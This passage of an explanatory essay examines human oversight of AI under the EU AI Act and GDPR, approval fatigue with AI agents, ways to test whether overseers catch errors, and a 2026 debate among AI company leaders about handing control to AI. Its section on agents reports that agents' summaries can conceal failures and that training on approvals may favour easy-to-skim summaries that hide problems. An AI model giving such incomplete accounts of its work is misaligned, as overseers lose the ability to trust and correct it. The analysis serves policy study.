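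Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable, since the experts can now write actual rules, but the states that oppose a binding treaty can still block one in 2028. On 3 December the ICRC renewed the call for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its law and policy blog.

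If the states choose a binding protocol, it will apply only to those that accept it. It could still make human control nearly non-derogable without relying on the right to life. Governments wrote the laws of war for emergencies, so these laws have no general clause that lets a state suspend them in one. But a protocol based on the September text would impose a flexible duty on states and would not give soldiers or civilians a right to a human decision.

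States that want an unconditional ban on targeting people could negotiate it among themselves, as supporters of the mine ban did in the 1990s when talks under the same convention produced only restrictions. Russia has already called discussions in other forums "counterproductive". The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty and would probably stay out of this one too.

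## The EU AI Act and AI agents: oversight scaled to risk and autonomy

Governments negotiating over autonomous weapons have not settled how much human control each context requires. For civilian systems, the EU has already adopted a flexible rule in Article 14 of its AI Act, which ties the amount of oversight to a system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it. The rule does not apply yet, and AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, will make it hard to follow.

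### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, which the European Commission expected to make up 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market, according to Laux and Ruschemeier. Some of these are regulated products or their safety components. The rest serve purposes listed in Annex III, in areas that include biometrics, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and the courts, according to the law firm DLA Piper.

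Suppose a university receives 12,000 applications a year for 1,000 places and buys software to score them. Because education is on the list, the software is probably high-risk. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the supplier must enable the university's overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
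- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The supplier can build these safeguards into the software or tell the university what to set up. Article 26(2) adds that the university must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions time. An admissions officer who can override any score but has 40 seconds for each file would have every ability on the list, but a court could still find that she did not provide the effective oversight that Article 14 requires.

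Article 14 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Software that suggests which essays to read first therefore needs less supervision than software that sends out rejections. The supplier cannot drop oversight, even if applicants consent. Article 14 is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR in this respect, but weaker in that it does not require a person to decide.

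Article 14 addresses the risk of trusting the machine too much but not the risk of trusting it too little. Laux and Ruschemeier see a value judgement in this, since lawmakers seem to have considered it worse to follow a wrong output than to reject a right one. A supplier could respond by designing software that nudges officers to overrule it often. The officers' mistakes would then harm applicants whom the software had correctly recommended.

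Some systems in the listed areas are exempt from Article 14. Under Article 6(3), a supplier can conclude from its own assessment that a system poses no significant risk, for example because it only checks an assessment that a person has already completed. Systems that profile people do not qualify. The exemption could cover software that compares a teacher's finished marks with her usual pattern and flags unusual ones. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the teacher may change a mark merely because the software flagged it, and that no authority reviews the supplier's conclusion before the product goes on sale.

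### Two people for one face

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. In Baum and Laux's terms, each checker is a gate, whereas the rest of the article requires only a switch.

A second check can prevent many mistakes. If cameras at a football stadium flagged 100 people as banned supporters and only 20 of them were, a steward who accepted a quarter of the false matches and 95 per cent of the true ones would turn away 20 innocent fans and 19 banned ones. If two such stewards judged independently and both had to agree, they would turn away 5 innocent fans and 18 banned ones. Most of this benefit would disappear if the second steward saw the first one's answer and tended to agree with it, so the word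 "separately" in the law is important.

The requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This exception can lift the requirement where a mistake does the most harm. A parliament could let one police officer confirm a match that leads to an arrest, while the stadium would still need two stewards to refuse someone entry.

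A second check would sometimes be impractical, for example at a remote border post with one guard on duty at night. This justifies an exemption for urgent cases, but not for a whole field of government. A law could let one officer stop a suspect who is about to board a train and require a colleague to check the match within the hour. Where a state uses the exemption, the rest of Article 14 still applies.

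### Complying with one law and breaching the other

The AI Act leaves the GDPR in place, so the university must comply with both. Suppose its admissions officers are well trained, know about automation bias and can override any score. In practice, they overrule the software for 11 of the 11,000 applicants below its cut-off.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that these could still be solely automated decisions under Article 22. They read the SCHUFA judgment as making this depend on whether the earlier automated result was decisive, even if the person responsible had real power to depart from it. On this reading, the university would need one of the three exceptions in Article 22. Without one, it would breach the GDPR even though it and the supplier had both met their oversight duties under the AI Act.

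The argument is plausible, but the CJEU has not ruled on a case like this. SCHUFA concerned a score that one company sold to another, and the judges did not say that an officer who reads a file carefully and agrees with the software has made no decision. The university would still have to show how its officers reached their conclusions, much as the Amsterdam judges expected of Uber. Good oversight should help it do so. In a 2021 opinion on the draft Act, the EU's data protection authorities said that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22.

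A supplier can also breach Article 14 when Article 22 does not apply. An officer might spend 40 minutes on every application and treat the score as a minor factor, so that Article 22 does not apply. If the supplier never told her that the score is unreliable for applicants over 25, she cannot properly understand the system's limits, and the supplier has probably breached Article 14.

Baum and Laux's contrast between human presence and effective oversight fits the wording of Article 22 better than it fits the case law, because the judges in Amsterdam required more than presence. A clearer difference is that Article 14 mostly concerns how companies design and organise oversight, while Article 22 concerns what happened to a particular applicant.

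### The dates after the 2026 amendments

Until late 2027, the GDPR will have to govern human oversight by itself. The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that the amendment came into force on 27 July. The new dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and, for 2030, from FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

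| Systems | Date for compliance |
|---|---|
| Systems in the areas that Annex III lists | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2030 |
| Parts of certain large EU databases | 31 December 2030 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* discusses a grace period for systems already on the market. Outside the public sector, the rules apply to such a system only if its design later changes significantly. A supplier therefore has reason to release a product before December 2027 and to avoid major improvements afterwards, including ones that would make it easier to oversee.

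### How to tell whether oversight works

An inspector who visits the university could use a checklist to confirm that someone has warned the officers about automation bias, that they have had training, and that there is a stop button. A university whose officers approve everything could still pass all three checks. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that such checklists are efficient but may lead inspectors to assume that oversight works when it does not.

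The alternative is to test real overseers. The university could plant 50 wrong scores among 1,000 old applications and count how many its officers catch. If they catch 30, the best estimate is that they notice 60 per cent of errors, but with so few planted errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 74 per cent. At ten minutes a file, this test would take about 167 hours. Narrowing the margin to five points either way would take about 370 planted errors and, at the same error rate, 7,400 files, or more than 1,200 hours. Planting errors more densely would save time but make officers more alert than they are in ordinary work.

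The results may also not apply in other settings. Langer and colleagues contrast self-driving vehicles, where overseers must stay vigilant for long periods, with hiring and credit scoring, where they may need training in moral reasoning. It is unclear how often an organisation should repeat the test, since a software update or a change of staff could invalidate the old result.

For some errors, there is no agreed right answer to test an overseer against. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which a supplier promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which breaks the promise, but interviewing one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who lets the result stand may be careless or may have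 sensibly recognised that the numbers are tiny. The test's designers would have to settle what fairness requires before they could mark her decision right or wrong.

European standards bodies are working on more specific requirements. Langer and colleagues warn that without them, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, while small companies might avoid useful systems because they can't tell what the law requires. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first, then a test if the checklist leaves doubt. Records are an option between the two. Laux and Ruschemeier mention that experts could examine the time stamps of oversight decisions, and a log showing that officers closed most files within eight seconds would be easy to collect and hard to explain away. For systems that can determine whether someone gets an education or a job, however, a test with planted errors seems worth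 the effort, because only a test can show that officers who take their time also notice mistakes.

### Two thousand approvals a day

AI agents make all of this harder. An agent is software, usually built on a language model, that works towards a goal through steps nobody specified in advance. The university might replace its scoring software with an agent that opens applications, checks certificates, converts foreign grades, writes to schools, books interviews and drafts rejections.

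If the agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds approving each one, the approvals take 16 hours and 40 minutes, more than two people can do in a full working day. Thirty seconds is also too short to check a foreign certificate. The university bought the software to save staff time, but at two minutes per action it would need more than eight people to supervise it.

Article 14's requirement that oversight be "commensurate" with a system's autonomy is therefore hard to meet for agents, because a more autonomous agent needs more oversight but also produces more work than its overseers can follow.

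Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way companies build agents makes oversight worse over time. Users face a stream of permission requests and stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. One of the sources they cite for this is an article by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, about a mode of its coding agent that the title calls "a safer way to skip permissions". Anthropic's decision to offer this mode suggests that approving every step is not a workable safeguard, even for people who chose to use the agent.

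Some experienced programmers take shortcuts too, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do or assuming that code is correct because it passes automated tests. Agents' reports can also conceal failures, so an overseer who reads only the summary may miss the steps that went wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could make this worse. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train later versions on it. If tired users approve confident, easy-to-skim summaries, the training will favour such summaries, and problems will become even harder to notice. They present this as a potential effect and do not measure how often it happens.

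They sum up their view as "oversight degrades the overseer", but the evidence supports a somewhat weaker claim. Much of it concerns people who let AI do their work, such as writing essays, and then think less critically or lose practice. A person who only reviews an agent's work may well lose skills in the same way, as Lisanne Bainbridge argued about automated industrial processes in 1983, but a study of essay writers does not establish this. Approval fatigue has more direct support, and the arithmetic alone is enough reason to expect it.

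Critics might reply that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This is a fair distinction. It shows that experience with search engines is a poor guide to agents, but not that people can't learn to supervise them.

Their remedies include regular breaks and separating the overseer from anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved. They also suggest reviewing related actions in batches. If the university grouped the 2,000 actions into 40 batches and spent six minutes on each, the work would fall to four hours. Batching suits drafts and code, which a person can inspect before they take effect, but not emails that the agent has already sent. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers' attention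 is also a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use against the staff it was meant to support.

Other researchers propose that people intervene less often. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, observes that people surrounded by automated processes will not have the time or capacity to control each one in detail. He proposes that people intervene temporarily and then let the system resume. A driver might pause automatic parking while small children walk past. Similarly, an admissions officer could stop all rejections of applicants from one school for a week while she investigates a complaint, and let the agent continue its other work. This saves a great deal of work, but it depends on someone noticing a reason to intervene.

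### Which steps are decisions about a person

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose matching the form of oversight to the risk, with people monitoring low-risk systems and taking an active part in the decisions of riskier ones. This is reasonable for a tool that does one thing, but an agent that both books interview rooms and rejects applicants has no single level of risk.

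It makes more sense to classify the steps. Baum and Laux use a self-driving car to show that a person's role depends on how one divides the process. The car may change lanes only after the driver confirms, choose its route unless the driver objects, and, within limits a person set beforehand, brake in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The university could likewise require an officer's decision for every rejection, let the agent book interviews unless someone objects, and restrict in advance whom it may email. Baum and Laux expect limits set in advance to remain workable for agents even where speed and scale make direct supervision impractical.

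Dividing the work this way makes a strict rule practical. The university sends 11,000 rejections a year, or 44 on each of 250 working days. If an officer spends ten minutes on each, that takes 7 hours and 20 minutes a day, less than half the time needed to approve every action at 30 seconds each. Someone who believes that no machine should make a serious decision alone can therefore accept agents, provided the rule applies only to serious decisions. The supplier should enforce the division outside the agent, for example by making it impossible to send a rejection without an officer's authorisation. Otherwise the agent would decide which cases are serious enough for a person to see.

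But the step that determines the outcome of an application may not look like a decision. For example, an applicant from Germany might have a final school grade of 1.3, which is excellent because 1.0 is the best possible. The agent assumes that higher numbers are better and records her as barely passing. Forty steps later, it proposes a rejection, and the officer agrees because the recorded grade is far below the requirement. The rejection resulted from an error in converting her grade, which is normally considered a clerical task.

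The reasoning in SCHUFA could cover the grade conversion, because the rejection drew strongly on it. But if that reasoning applied without limit, almost every step would count as a decision, and the university would again need 2,000 approvals. It would be more practical to let the agent convert grades and require the officer deciding on a rejection to see the original certificate next to the converted grade. She could then catch the mistake within her ten minutes.

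A failure to act is harder to deal with. If the agent never asks a school for a missing reference, the application may lapse as incomplete without any person or machine having rejected it. The effect on the applicant is the same as a rejection, but a rule that applies only when the agent proposes a decision would not cover her. The university should therefore treat a lapsed application as a rejection and send it to an officer too.

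### The argument among AI companies

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued about handing decisions to AI on a much larger scale. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI (systems far more intelligent than people). The report relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. The reasoning it attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others applies the argument from fewer errors to society as a whole: once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to give it control would be irrational or even unethical.

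Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Neither named Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a particular task from beginning to end. He said more automation would often be desirable and save lives in tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He also thought it might make sense to slow or stop some uses,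 including AI that develops more powerful AI without enough human supervision. Axios stood by its report.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his previous remarks. Some of them fit his distinction. In February he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and many such cases are tasks. He also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions. A passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* fits less well. It describes, as only one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people, perhaps based on human values. Distributing a society's resources is much closer to governing than to driving a car.

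Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), reported that Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He thinks they repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. He has a point, since a university can't use a belief in human agency to determine whether its agent may reject an applicant. But his own appeal to "legitimate democratic processes" doesn't answer that question either. All of these companies compete to sell AI and have reasons to sound reassuring. Castro suggests they may disagree less in practice than their language implies.

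The distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but it weakens when many institutions delegate the same task. An agent that chooses one university's medical students has completed a task, but if every university in the country uses the same agent, it determines who becomes a doctor, although no one voted to let AI govern medical education. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, criticises a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take increasing control of institutions. He said in a lecture that people share this view because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), which he presents as his own view and not necessarily OpenAI's.

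### A person's claim and a society's claim

The company leaders were mostly discussing whether humanity stays in charge. An applicant who wants a person to read her file is asking for something different, and a country could provide either one without the other.

Suppose a parliament votes, after a long public debate, to let software choose all university students. It publishes the criteria, reviews them every year and can end the scheme at any time. Society is still in charge, even though no applicant gets a human decision. In another country, an admissions officer reads each application carefully and decides it, but applies a policy that an AI system wrote and that neither ministers nor voters understand well enough to change. That society has lost control of who receives an education. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears this kind of loss more than killer robots.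 He thinks people may stop understanding the systems that run finance, politics and science.

The two claims also differ over consent. An applicant who prefers a quick answer from software can perhaps give up her own claim to a human decision, but not other citizens' share in controlling the system. If software made fewer mistakes, that would weaken the case for a human decision on her application. It would weaken the case for democratic control much less, because a parliament can keep accurate software and still have the power to replace it. Amodei similarly sets an absolute rule for governing, that society should "never" trade self-determination for efficiency or security, while his view of individual tasks depends on the case.

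Human decisions in individual cases can still help a society stay in charge, because they maintain people's skills. A parliament that wanted to take admissions back from software after twenty years would need officers who still knew how to judge an application. For this reason, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly work without AI. If officers decided a random 5 per cent of the university's 12,000 applications unaided, at 20 minutes each, this would take 200 hours a year. The 600 applicants in the sample would have no better claim to a human decision than the other 11,400, but everyone would benefit from the officers' practice.
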